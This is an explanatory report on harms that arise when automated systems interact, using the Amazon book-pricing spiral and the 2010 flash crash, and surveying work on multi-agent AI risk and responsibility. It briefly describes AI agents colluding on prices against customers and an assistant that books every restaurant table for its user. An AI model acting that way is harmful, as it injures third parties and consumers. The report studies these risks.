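# Harms from interacting automated systems when no single model is to blame

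## What it means for a harm to have no single culpable system

An emergent harm is harm that several automated systems produce by interacting, when none of them would have produced it alone. The best-known example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell steeply and mostly recovered in the same afternoon while trading programs reacted to one another's orders. Companies now give AI agents tasks that bring them into contact with other companies' agents, so such harm can arise well outside finance. Each system may do exactly what its makers built it to do, which leaves investigators without an obvious culprit. It is also unclear which AI developer, if any, would have to report the event under laws that require developers to disclose serious incidents.

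In a mild case from 2011, two booksellers on Amazon, profnath and bordeebook, each offered a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work of developmental biology. Amazon let outside sellers set prices with algorithms that took account of other sellers' prices, according to The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011). Eisen, the biologist whose laboratory wanted a copy, worked out the two pricing rules from the listed prices in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). Once a day, profnath's price moved to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook's price moved to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each daily round therefore multiplied the price by about 1.268. Eight rounds are enough to raise the price from the $3.54 million Eisen saw on his second day of watching to the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price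 dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97.

Neither rule is strange on its own. A seller who has a copy may want to be the cheapest by a few cents. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and meant to buy the rival copy if an order came in, which would explain its markup. If the rival's price is fixed, either rule gives a fixed price. Prices spiral only when the two rules' multipliers have a product greater than 1, and neither seller chose that product. Eisen observed that neither program had a check against absurd prices, and a ceiling in either one would have stopped the climb. Whether the programs were faulty for lacking one depends on what a careful bookseller in 2011 should have foreseen.

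### Models, agents and the organisations behind them

An AI model is a trained program that turns inputs into outputs. The familiar kind is a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a model joined to tools and a control loop so that it can act in several steps towards a goal. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework funded by the Australian industry department, distinguishes an agent's "harness" from its "scaffold". The harness is the software that runs the loop. It turns the model's plan into an action and returns the outcome to the model as new input. The scaffold adds tools, memory and access to other services.

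"System" covers both AI agents and programs with no trained model, such as the booksellers' two rules. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey by 44 researchers for the Cooperative AI Foundation, concede that the line between an agent and a mere system is not always clear.

The developer is the organisation that builds a model. EU law uses the related term "provider" for whoever places a model or system on the market. The deployer is the organisation or person that runs an AI system for its own purposes, and some authors write "operator" instead. The booksellers on Amazon were the deployers, and the developers may have been other firms, since Eisen learned that several companies were selling pricing services to retailers. AI agents can involve more parties, because the firm that writes the harness may not be the firm that trained the model.

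### One developer, one faulty system, or no faulty system

Three situations can look the same to the person who suffers the harm.

In the one-developer case, all the agents run on models from a single developer. This is likely to be common because, as Hammond and colleagues note, software is cheap to copy and one expensive training run can serve millions of instances. When the copies interact harmfully, there may be no single copy to blame. But one organisation still built the model behind them all and can change it, even if the agents have hundreds of deployers.

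A harm can involve systems from several developers and still come from a defect in only one of them. Suppose a pricing program with a misplaced decimal point publishes an absurd figure, and a dozen programs that work correctly react to it. The chain of reactions may be long and take months to trace, but it starts with a defect for which one organisation is responsible.

In the no-fault case, the systems again come from several developers, and each meets its specification and any reasonable standard of care, but their combination causes harm. Better records help less here, because even an investigator with a perfect record would find several organisations, none of which did anything wrong. Of the three cases, only this one is hard in principle. The booksellers' loop belongs here if running a pricing program without a ceiling was acceptable practice at the time. If it was not, both sellers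 were at fault, and the only remaining difficulty is dividing responsibility between them.

Reid and colleagues offer a similar classification, based on how much common governance the agents share. One organisation may govern all the agents, several organisations may deploy them under agreed rules, or the agents may interact on public infrastructure with no central authority. The two classifications do not always group agents the same way. A bank can govern every agent in its claims office even though the models come from three developers, and copies of one developer's model can interact on the open internet while acting for strangers.

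### Cause, blame, payment and disclosure

People who ask who was responsible for an accident may be asking any of four things, and the answers can come apart.

A harm often has several causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, tracing a computer-related accident usually leads in several directions because a single error is seldom behind it. Both booksellers' rules were causes of the $23.7 million price, because the price would not have climbed if either rule had been absent. That alone does not make either seller blameworthy, since blame also requires some failing, such as carelessness or bad intent.

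Liability is the legal question of who must pay, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that writers frequently conflate it with responsibility as a whole. Hammond and colleagues see two obstacles to assigning liability for harms involving AI agents. The first is that liability often depends on a failure to take reasonable care, so if neither the developer nor the user intended the harm or should have expected it, perhaps neither is liable. Courts have so far decided few cases on what developers and users should expect of an AI agent. The second obstacle is dividing liability among the parties behind several agents. Under joint and several liability, the injured person can recover the whole sum from any one liable party, and the liable parties settle the shares among themselves. This doctrine applies only if somebody is liable, so it may not help when nobody was at fault.

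A victim can also be compensated without anyone being found at fault. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) suggests treating some AI agents, chiefly those whose owner is dead or untraceable, as maritime law treats ships. A court can arrest a ship and sell it to meet a claim when the owners don't appear, without supposing that the ship did wrong. When a harm emerges from interactions among several agents, however, the claimant would still have to show which of them to seize.

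Disclosure depends least on establishing fault. A duty to report can attach to an event, as it does in the reporting laws of the European Union and California, and an organisation can describe an event long before anyone settles who was at fault. But the duty works only if someone covered by the rule knows of the event. The two Amazon sellers apparently did not know what their programs were doing as the price rose past twenty million dollars. A customer did know, but customers have no duty to report.

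### Many hands, normal accidents and the responsibility gap

Philosophers and sociologists studied harms with no single culprit long before AI agents existed. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Thompson (1980) described "the problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it becomes hard to hold any of them morally responsible. He thought that blaming whoever is at the top of the hierarchy and blaming everyone collectively both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to examine each person's causal contribution and whether that person acted freely and knowingly.

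This approach has to deal with a common excuse, that someone else would have done the same. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, replies that if the excuse clears one person, it clears all the others too, and nobody is responsible. He therefore counts a contribution as a cause even if the outcome would have happened without it, an idea that formal tests of causation are meant to make precise. He also accepts that the damage may be larger than everyone's fair shares of blame combined. His remedy is to appoint independent, well-informed overseers who must monitor how the organisation works and correct its structure, so that someone is answerable for the next failure.

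That remedy needs an organisation with the power to appoint someone. Two rival booksellers have no such organisation in common, but they do share Amazon's marketplace, where Amazon could presumably have capped prices. Agents that meet on the open internet may not even share a marketplace.

In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computing, which Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) restate: many hands, the habit of treating bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and an industry that owns its software without being liable for it. Developers who excuse a bug as unavoidable still admit that it existed, but when no single system is at fault, they can truthfully deny that there was one.

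In 1984 the sociologist Charles Perrow used the term "normal accidents" for a type of industrial disaster that he linked to two properties of a system. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators cannot readily understand at the time. Tight coupling means that a failure spreads fast and leaves little chance of recovery. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a pump shutdown, a stuck valve and a misleading indicator combined to cause a partial meltdown.

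In *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, published in Nautilus, Chris Clearfield and James Owen Weatherall apply Perrow's two properties to financial markets. They also argue that a market can drift into a critical state in which an ordinary trade sets off a crash, much as any grain of sand can start a slide on a steep pile. They think it is a mistake to ask which trader caused the flash crash. That conclusion seems hasty, because the sandpile analogy does not establish that the market was in such a state that day. If it was, people had helped to put it there, since Clearfield and Weatherall mention that trading firms relied on similar models and the same kinds of automatic stop. One can ask who made those choices even if nobody was at fault for the trade that set off the crash.

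The third idea concerns machines that learn. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) explains that responsibility for a machine normally follows control over it. The operator is responsible for what the machine does while it works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it has a flaw. For some accidents nobody is responsible, and society covers the cost through taxes or insurance. A machine that changes its own rules in use upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, at great cost to his firm. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases where nobody has enough control over a machine to be fairly held responsible for what it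 does.

The gap he describes arises within a single machine, whereas the surprise in the booksellers' case came from the interaction between two programs. Neither program learned, and anyone who had read either rule could have predicted its output to the cent, given the other seller's price. Simpler or more predictable models would therefore not remove the problem, although models that learn probably make it worse.

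What counts as a surprise also changes over time. Thompson argues that an executive cannot plead ignorance of a particular mistake if mistakes of that kind were probable. Eisen thought his laboratory could not have stumbled on the only such price spiral. Once sellers knew of these spirals, a seller who set no price ceiling had a weaker excuse, so a case that was no one's fault in 2011 might be plain negligence some years later.

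### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of AI agents by what the agents are trying to achieve and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal choose actions that don't fit together. The survey includes a small experiment on making way for an emergency vehicle. The researchers trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on the US convention of pulling over to the right, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while copies without this training failed in 2 of 40. Each model followed a rule that works well among drivers who share it. The experiment shows how miscoordination can arise, but little about how often it would occur on a road. Because both models came from one developer, it also only simulates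 an encounter between different developers' systems.

Conflict has a broader meaning in the survey than in ordinary speech. It is any outcome, among agents whose goals differ but overlap, that could have been better for at least one agent without being worse for another. One of the survey's examples is an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so its user can decide later. This serves the user, but everyone else finds the restaurants full. The booksellers' loop arguably counts too, since both sellers would have done better at a price that somebody might pay.

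Collusion is unwanted cooperation, such as when rival firms' pricing programs keep prices high at customers' expense. Programs can collude without any developer intending it, because they may learn that it is profitable. It is hard to attribute intent to a simple trading algorithm, and Hammond and colleagues add that existing law may not cover every form of collusion between AI systems.

These three classes depend on the agents' goals, but some failures have little to do with goals. For those, the survey separately lists seven risk factors. One is network effects, where a small change in a few agents or their connections alters the behaviour of the whole group. Another is destabilising dynamics, where systems that adapt to one another fall into feedback loops. The survey places the flash crash under these two factors, not under any of the three classes.

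## The flash crash of 2010 and the official inquiry

On Thursday 6 May 2010, US share prices were already down on news of the Greek debt crisis when, shortly after 2:30 pm, they fell by more than a further 5% within minutes. They recovered almost as quickly. The crash also affected futures markets, so staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees those markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share markets, spent almost five months working out what had happened. Their joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), describes a very large automated sale and how many other programs reacted to it.

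### Order books, futures and fast traders

An order book is an exchange's list of standing offers to buy and sell, arranged by price. A market has liquidity when someone can trade a large amount at once without moving the price far, which requires plenty of orders close to the current price. A seller who uses up the highest offers to buy must accept lower ones. In a thin book, which has few orders near the current price, a big sale can therefore push the price down steeply even if nobody has changed their mind about what the shares are worth.

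A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. The E-Mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. An investor who owns shares and fears a fall can hedge by selling E-Minis, because a gain on the contracts would offset the loss on the shares. Two weeks after the crash, CFTC chairman Gary Gensler told a U.S. Senate hearing that the E-Mini made up about 80% of the stock index futures market (*Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*, 2010).

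The E-Mini and the shares in the index should move together. When the E-Mini is cheaper, arbitrageurs buy it and sell either the shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the index and trades like a share. This keeps the prices in line, but it also spreads a fall in one market to the other within moments.

High-frequency traders are firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second and hold positions only briefly. Many act as go-betweens, buying from sellers who are in a hurry and reselling soon afterwards. They add liquidity while there is somebody to resell to, but they do not want to keep what they buy.

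### The sell program

The market was volatile well before the crash. Gensler told the senators that one key measure of volatility had risen 61% above the previous day's level. At 2:32 p.m. a large investor began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it already held. The joint report describes the seller only as a mutual fund complex, but the magazine Mother Jones (2010) identified it as Waddell & Reed Financial of Kansas. The CFTC and SEC's earlier *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) explained that the Commodity Exchange Act generally forbids the staff to disclose more about individual traders.

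To sell so many contracts, the investor used an execution algorithm, a program that cuts a large order into small ones and feeds them into the market. It was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, without regard to price or time. A busy market can usually absorb more than a quiet one, so a seller who trades in proportion to volume has some reason to expect little effect on the price. Gensler said that in some cases investors pick an algorithm with a few clicks on a pull-down menu that the executing firm provides. The investor is then deploying a program that another firm developed, and may know little about how it behaves under stress.

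According to the joint report, the same investor had made a sale at least this large within the previous year. For that sale, the investor combined manual orders with several algorithms that used price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, whereas the whole sale on 6 May took about 20 minutes.

### How trading by others speeds up the seller

An example with invented numbers shows why the rule could work so fast. Suppose other traders exchange 1,000 contracts every minute whatever happens. In its first minute the program sells 9% of that, or 90 contracts. How much it sells afterward depends on what the buyers do with those 90.

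If the buyers keep the 90 contracts the program sold, the total volume for the minute is 1,090, and the program sells 98 in the next minute. But the buyers may be fast traders who pass each contract on to one another four times within the minute. Each of the 90 contracts then counts five times, so the volume is 1,000 plus 450, or 1,450, and the program sells 131 in the next minute. If they pass each contract on eleven times, the program sells 187.

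| Trades per contract sold | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 4 | Later minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the buyer keeps it) | 90 | 98 | 99 | 99 | steady at about 99 |
| 5 (four resales) | 90 | 131 | 149 | 157 | levels off at about 164 |
| 12 (eleven resales) | 90 | 187 | 292 | 406 | keeps growing |

If the program sells *s* contracts in one minute and each contract sold accounts for *m* trades, it sells 0.09 × (1,000 + *m* × *s*) contracts in the next. Sales level off if 0.09 × *m* is below 1, and above that they keep growing until the order runs out. The threshold is a little over eleven trades per contract. The seller chose the 0.09 and the other firms' programs determined *m*, so nobody chose their product. The booksellers' price spiral had the same structure.

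Real trading is much more complicated than this example. Much of the volume on 6 May was unrelated to this seller, and the joint report does not count how often each contract changed hands. The example illustrates how the feedback works, but it can't establish that sales passed the tipping point that day.

### From 2:41 to the five-second pause

At first there were enough buyers. High-frequency traders and other intermediaries bought some of the contracts, as did investors who wanted to hold them. Arbitrageurs bought others while selling SPY or individual shares, which moved part of the selling pressure into the share market.

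Then the high-frequency traders began to sell what they had accumulated, so they were competing with the big seller for the same buyers. Between 2:41 and 2:44 the price of the E-Mini fell by about 3%, and arbitrage took SPY down by about 3% as well. All this selling raised volume, so the big seller's program sold faster under its 9% rule.

In the most intense phase, between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders bought and resold contracts among themselves so quickly that the joint report compares it to a game of "hot potato". They traded over 27,000 contracts in those 14 seconds, about 49% of all E-Mini trading, but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. The 9% rule counted these trades the same as 27,000 contracts going to investors who meant to keep them.

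Traders normally take high volume as a sign of liquidity. Gensler testified that E-Mini volume between 2:30 and 3:00 was ten times higher, but that the gap between the best buy and sell offers had widened and sell orders had come to dominate the order book. Sellers could therefore no longer rely on volume to judge how much the market could absorb.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. The safeguard applies when the last price would trigger a series of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price drops to a given level, and those sales would push the price outside a fixed range. For the E-Mini the range was six index points either way. The safeguard had also halted E-Mini trading several times during the financial crisis of autumn 2008. After the pause that day, the price rebounded. Because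 a five-second pause could reverse the fall, the fall probably had little to do with the value of American companies, and the staff concluded that liquidity had briefly run short.

The big seller kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising. By 2:45 its program had sold about 35,000 contracts, which left about 40,000 for the last six minutes or so. It was selling about two and a half times as fast during the recovery as during the fall. So the speed of the sale cannot explain the crash by itself, and it also mattered whether anyone was ready to buy.

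### Shares at a cent and at $100,000

By then, a second shortage of liquidity had begun in individual shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had systems that automatically paused trading when prices moved past a preset limit. Pausing is prudent for a single firm because it gives staff time to check whether the data are wrong or the firm has taken on too much risk. But when many firms' systems paused within the same few minutes, much of the order book disappeared. Some firms came back with more cautious prices, and others stayed out.

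In some shares, the only quotes left were "stub quotes". A market maker, a firm that must quote both a buying and a selling price, could technically meet that obligation by posting prices so extreme that it never expected to trade at them. Market orders, which are instructions to trade at the best price available, now traded against those quotes. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. According to staff slides that the SEC (2010) published later in May, about 3.55 million shares changed hands for $557,516 in 11,510 trades at prices down by 90% or more, an average of about 16 cents a share.

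According to the preliminary report, about 86% of securities had a daily low less than 10% below their 2:40 price. Exchange-traded funds, which like SPY usually track an index, were hit hardest, making up about 70% of the securities that fell by 60% or more.

After the market closed, the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator agreed to cancel trades at prices 60% or more away from the 2:40 level. They cancelled over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities. This undid some of the harm without anyone deciding who was at fault, but the cutoff was crude, since an investor who had sold at 59% below the earlier price got nothing back. Senator Jim Bunning called the cancellations arbitrary and said they bailed out sellers who had chosen to use market orders. Uncertainty about cancellation may also have made the crash worse, because a firm that buys at a low price and hedges the purchase elsewhere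 is left with an unhedged position if an exchange later cancels only the first trade. The FIA, a futures industry trade association, listed this uncertainty among the factors that the staff were still examining in late May.

### How the agencies investigated

The two agencies announced a review on the day of the crash (SEC, 2010). Their preliminary report, published twelve days later on 18 May, set out six lines of inquiry. One was whether falling prices for index products had led to the waves of selling in individual shares, or the other way round. Another was a suspected severe shortage of buyers, which the withdrawal of electronic market makers may have worsened. The other four were differences between exchanges' rules, stub quotes, the use of market and stop-loss orders, and the heavy losses in exchange-traded funds.

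Protective rules at different exchanges can interfere with one another. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in shares whose prices were moving sharply, to give more buyers time to arrive. Other exchanges kept trading at full speed, and orders could go there instead of waiting. Some people told the inquiry's staff that the slow mode had reduced liquidity in the market, while others thought it had restored it. Separately, two exchanges had stopped routing orders to NYSE Arca, the main listing exchange for exchange-traded funds, shortly before 2:40. The rules allowed this whenever another exchange repeatedly took more than a second to respond.

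The staff had found no evidence of a "fat finger" error (somebody typing the wrong number), hacking or terrorism, though they could not yet rule out any of them. Any of these would have meant that a particular person or group was to blame. The six lines of inquiry mainly concerned how the parts of the market interacted.

At the Senate hearing, the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, said her staff did not yet know why "the first domino fell", but that several factors had magnified the market's fall, whatever began it. The agencies could act on those factors straight away. By the day of the hearing, the exchanges had proposed a five-minute trading pause in any S&P 500 share whose price moved by 10% or more within five minutes.

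The rest took so long partly because there was so much data. Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) quotes the SEC as saying that its staff had analysed trades in over 19 billion shares, along with the best prices for more than 7,800 securities on each exchange in each millisecond of the day. The preliminary report adds that firms and exchanges did not record their data in a standard form, and that collecting it was only partly automated. The staff had to check everything before they could put events in order.

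The futures side was easier because the CFTC could use records from a single exchange that linked each trade to an account and put the trades within each second in sequence. About 250 firms had executed E-Mini trades for thousands of accounts between 2:00 and 3:00, and the staff began with the accounts that had the ten largest positions on each side. Nearly all of these had both bought and sold, but one had only sold, from about 2:32 to about 2:51, and its sales averaged 9% of the volume. This let the staff identify the seller within twelve days, but they needed another four and a half months to explain how the sale fitted into the rest of the day's events.

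They also had advantages that few investigators of software failures have. US law requires exchanges and brokers to keep trading records and give them to their regulator, and both agencies can subpoena documents and testimony. Trading records can show that a firm's orders vanished at a given moment, but usually not why. The staff learned about the automatic pauses and the worries about bad data from interviews with the firms. Schapiro thanked the staff for interviewing market participants as well as for going through the data (ThinkAdvisor, 2010).

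The joint report is dated 30 September 2010, 147 days after the crash. Adam Sussman, an analyst at the consultancy TABB Group, told The Trade (*Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun*) that the inquiry might have taken a few weeks if the SEC had already had a consolidated audit trail, a single record of orders across markets of the kind it later required. He was not sure that the time saved was worth the $4 billion he expected the system to cost.

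### A trigger without a culprit

The staff concluded that a large automated sale in an already strained market set off the fall, and that other programs' reactions made it far worse. They did not accuse the seller, or any other firm, of causing the crash. According to the title page, the two commissions themselves took no view on the findings.

Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote a day later in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit". He pointed to the sale, but also to the bad news from Europe, the shortage of buyers and the links between markets. In the trade press, WatersTechnology's *SEC-CFTC Find Flash-Crash Smoking Gun* instead describes the selling algorithm as the villain and says that regulators had traced the crash to a single trade.

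Chilton's reading fits the evidence better than the second, though the second is understandable because the joint report's sequence of events begins with that trade. The same investor had sold as many contracts before, more slowly, and on 6 May prices rose while its program was selling at its fastest. The seller's choices are still open to criticism. A price limit would have stopped the program as prices fell, and the investor had used more careful settings for the earlier sale. The joint report leaves open whether ignoring price in such a nervous market fell below the standard of a careful trader.

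At the hearing, Bunning said that, as far as anyone yet knew, the markets had worked as they were supposed to under the rules in place. He complained that the SEC had made significant changes to those rules over a decade and that nobody in government had considered how they all worked together. On that view, the people best placed to prevent the crash were government officials who had taken no part in the trading.

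The main programs in the joint report's account were rule-based. People had written the 9% rule, the limits at which firms' systems paused and the conditions for halting the E-Mini, and the feedback between these rules did not depend on any program having learned from data. An investigator could state the seller's rule in one sentence and still need months to work out its effects. Even after the report, academics disputed how much the big seller had contributed, and in 2015 US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, of helping to cause the crash.

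## Why later studies disagreed about the cause of the crash

Criticism of the joint report began within days, and researchers were still publishing rival explanations nine years after the crash. They largely agreed on when prices fell and by how much, but disagreed about the importance of the 75,000-contract sale, the behaviour of high-frequency traders and the state of the links between markets. Better records have settled some of these points, but others depend on what a person means by "cause".

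### The first objections

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange defended the big seller by pointing out that its 75,000 contracts were only about 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume. But the seller sold them in 20 minutes, and a market can absorb far less in that time than over a whole day. The sale was also the largest one-day change in any trader's E-Mini position so far that year.

Nanex, a market data company, disputed a basic fact. It argued that the big seller had never submitted a marketable order, meaning one priced to trade at once against an offer already in the book. If so, the seller had only waited for buyers to come to it, and other traders must have pushed the price down. The economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen later obtained the seller's own records and found that half of its sell orders were market orders, as Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, note.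 (Three of the main studies share that title.)

The finance scholar Varma (2010), in *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing*, asked why the trouble seemed to start after the sale of only about 3,300 contracts, worth $180 million, which is not an outlandish amount for the E-Mini. He wanted a comparison with other days on which somebody had sold a few thousand contracts quickly. He called it "pure speculation" that fast trading had misled the seller's program into selling faster, and thought the staff should have tested the claim with a simulation. His most serious objection, for anyone looking for a cause, is that most of the data on individual shares came at one-minute intervals, so a reader could see that prices fell and order books shrank in the same minute, but not which happened first.

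Varma was less persuasive about the "hot potato" trading. He asked why high-frequency traders ended up with 200 more contracts if they were desperate to get rid of them. But 200 is under 1% of what they traded in those seconds, and firms that mostly trade with one another cannot all reduce their holdings at once.

### One-sided selling and the VPIN measure

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2010), in *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’*, shifted attention from one seller to the balance of buying and selling across the market. Their theory starts with the risk that any market maker may buy from someone who knows the price is about to fall, and then probably have to resell at a loss. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2012), in *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World*, call order flow "toxic" when it causes market makers such losses, which they may not realise they are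 making.

An older model gives the probability that an order comes from an informed trader as

αμ / (αμ + 2ε)

Here α is the chance of news in a given period, and μ is the rate at which informed traders send orders when there is news. Uninformed buyers and uninformed sellers each send orders at the rate ε. Suppose there is news in 40% of periods, informed traders send 50 orders a minute when there is news, and uninformed buyers and sellers each send 40 a minute. The probability is then 20 / (20 + 80), or 20%.

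Nobody can see which traders are informed, so Easley and his co-authors estimate toxicity from the imbalance between buying and selling. They call their measure VPIN, for "volume-synchronized probability of informed trading". For the E-Mini, they divided trading into buckets of 40,000 contracts, about a fiftieth of an average day's volume. In each bucket, they estimated how many contracts eager buyers bought and eager sellers sold, then divided the difference by 40,000. VPIN is the average of this fraction over 50 buckets. It is 0 if buying and selling match in every bucket and 1 if every bucket is entirely one-sided.

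By their calculation, VPIN reached its highest level in the E-Mini's history by 2:30, two minutes before the big sale began. If so, the market was already in danger before the seller acted. They argued that toxic order flow helped drive market makers away, and that the crash might not have happened if those firms had stayed. In this account, the fast traders who left were mainly protecting themselves. They proposed a futures contract on VPIN to help market makers manage the risk. They had also applied for a patent on the measure and disclosed a financial interest in it.

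In *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2011), Andersen and Bondarenko recalculated VPIN from the full sequence of E-Mini trades between January 2008 and July 2010. Just before the crash, VPIN was about 0.53. It had been higher on 26 earlier days, or about once a month, and it reached its record only after the crash was over. The result depends on where the first bucket begins, so they tried 400 starting points, and none produced a record before the crash.

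They also found a flaw in how the original version labelled trades. It counted all the contracts traded in a minute as purchases if the price rose over that minute, and as sales if it fell. Suppose a bucket takes ten minutes to fill at an even pace, and the price rises in six of them and falls in four. The bucket then holds 24,000 purchases and 16,000 sales, and the imbalance is 0.2. In a busy market, a bucket can fill in less than a minute. All 40,000 contracts then usually get the same label, which makes the imbalance 1 regardless of the actual mix of purchases and sales. On 6 May, buckets filled that fast between about 2:40 and 2:55. Heavy trading alone was therefore enough to make VPIN soar during the crash.

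Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) replied that they did not advocate the method the critics had attacked. By then they preferred to split each minute's volume into purchases and sales according to how far the price had moved. Andersen and Bondarenko (2013) answered in *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute*, a working paper released before the reply was printed, that they had tested the newer method too and that VPIN had still been higher on 49 earlier days.

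The two sides also disagreed about what makes a reading extreme. Easley and his co-authors stressed that VPIN had stayed in its top 1% for more than an hour before the crash, a result Andersen and Bondarenko could not reproduce. VPIN produces about 50 readings a day, so even one in the top 1% could turn up every other trading day. Andersen and Bondarenko preferred to count the days on which VPIN passed a given level. They also tried a much simpler indicator, the VIX, which uses option prices to measure how much volatility traders expect. Relative to its average over the previous month, the VIX was already close to its 99th percentile at 2:00, while the newer VPIN was at about its 80th.

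The critics have the stronger argument about the record before the crash, but their own data support part of the theory. When Andersen and Bondarenko let purchases and sales in different buckets cancel out, they found that active selling increasingly outweighed active buying from about 1:00 until the end of the crash. One-sided selling was therefore under way long before the big seller's program started. It is less clear whether anyone could have used this as a warning, since a measure of selling pressure may only reflect the accompanying fall in prices.

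Other measures may predict flash crashes better. Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues (2014) tested several in a simulated market, and those using the most detailed order-book data predicted crashes best. The same measures did best on a small set of real data from 2010. These results are encouraging, but the simulated traders had no intelligence, and the researchers already knew about the crash in the real data.

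### What the account records showed

Kirilenko and his co-authors could trace trades to individual accounts because their record of each E-Mini trade during regular hours on 3–6 May included codes for the buyer's and seller's accounts. It covered more than 15,000 accounts. However, their agreement with the official inquiry is not independent confirmation, because several of them had worked for the CFTC and the joint report based part of its account of the E-Mini on an early version of their paper.

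The researchers first identified the intermediaries, the accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large positions. An intermediary had to trade at least ten contracts on one of the three days before the crash and end those days with a position averaging no more than 5% of its volume. It also had to keep its position within a narrow range from minute to minute. The researchers called the 16 most active of these accounts high-frequency traders and the others market makers. They classified the accounts using only the earlier days, so they did not have to assume anything about how these firms would behave in a crash.

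The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and the market makers never more than 1,500. Yet in the minutes before the crash, investors building short positions sold about 30,000 more contracts than investors building long positions bought. Arbitrageurs and similar traders took on most of the difference, probably while selling shares. These limits on holdings may answer Varma's question about the 3,300 contracts, which were a small amount for the market but would have nearly filled the high-frequency traders' usual capacity.

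The researchers then measured how each group's holdings moved with prices, second by second, and tested whether the pattern changed on 6 May. While prices fell, it changed significantly for the slower market makers but not for high-frequency traders. High-frequency traders' share of the day's volume dropped from 34% to 29%, but total volume more than doubled, so over the whole day they traded more contracts than usual. This fits poorly with the idea that the fastest firms abandoned the E-Mini.

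High-frequency traders could have worsened the crash without changing how they traded. Shortly before the five-second halt, they sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, while prices fell further. They also tended to trade just before prices changed. On the three ordinary days, they accounted for 34% of the contracts that eager buyers bought, but 58% of the last 100 such contracts before the price rose. Kirilenko and his co-authors compare this with "sniping", in which a fast trader takes an out-of-date offer before a slower firm can withdraw it. Trading this way is profitable on a normal day, but it does little to help a market that is running out of buyers.

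Kirilenko and colleagues changed their wording over the years. In May 2011 they concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. In the May 2014 version, they wrote that these firms had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by demanding to trade immediately ahead of others. In the abstract of the 2017 article, they report only that the firms' trading pattern did not change. The trading records covered the same few days, so the main change was probably in how willing the researchers were to infer causes from the trades.

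### When arbitrage stopped linking the markets

The account records cover only one exchange, whereas Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash*, studied the connection between several. Arbitrageurs normally connect a large seller of E-Minis with buyers in other markets. Menkveld (2017) explains that if arbitrage breaks down, the seller can reach only buyers in the E-Mini market, and the same order moves the price further.

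The two economists combined the big seller's records with snapshots of the order book every 25 milliseconds. They estimated that arbitrage between the E-Mini and SPY broke down at about 2:44:27, a minute before the halt, and that normal pricing returned at about 2:53:33. In an article for INSEAD Knowledge, they add that the shares whose prices first diverged between trading venues were the first to crash. On this view the seller was partly a victim, because selling in a market cut off from the others cost it a lot of money. The economists blame the fragmentation of trading among many venues, though they call their evidence only "suggestive".

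Much of the E-Mini's fall had already happened by 2:44, while arbitrage was still pulling SPY down with it. A breakdown in arbitrage at 2:44:27 would have come too late to cause that part of the fall. It could have steepened the last minute of the fall, but it could also have been a result of prices moving too fast for arbitrageurs to keep up.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, found that until the halt, orders for SPY on Nasdaq's exchange in New Jersey still responded to E-Mini price changes in Chicago within 7 or 8 milliseconds. Light takes almost 4 milliseconds to cover the distance. After the halt, the response disappeared until about 2:55. The earlier response suggests that arbitrageurs' systems were receiving the prices but not closing the gap. Aldrich and his co-authors suspect that the arbitrageurs had bought so many E-Minis and sold so much SPY that they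 had reached the position limits agreed with the firms that clear their trades. If so, sensible limits on each firm's risk contributed to the price gap between the markets.

### The order book by the millisecond

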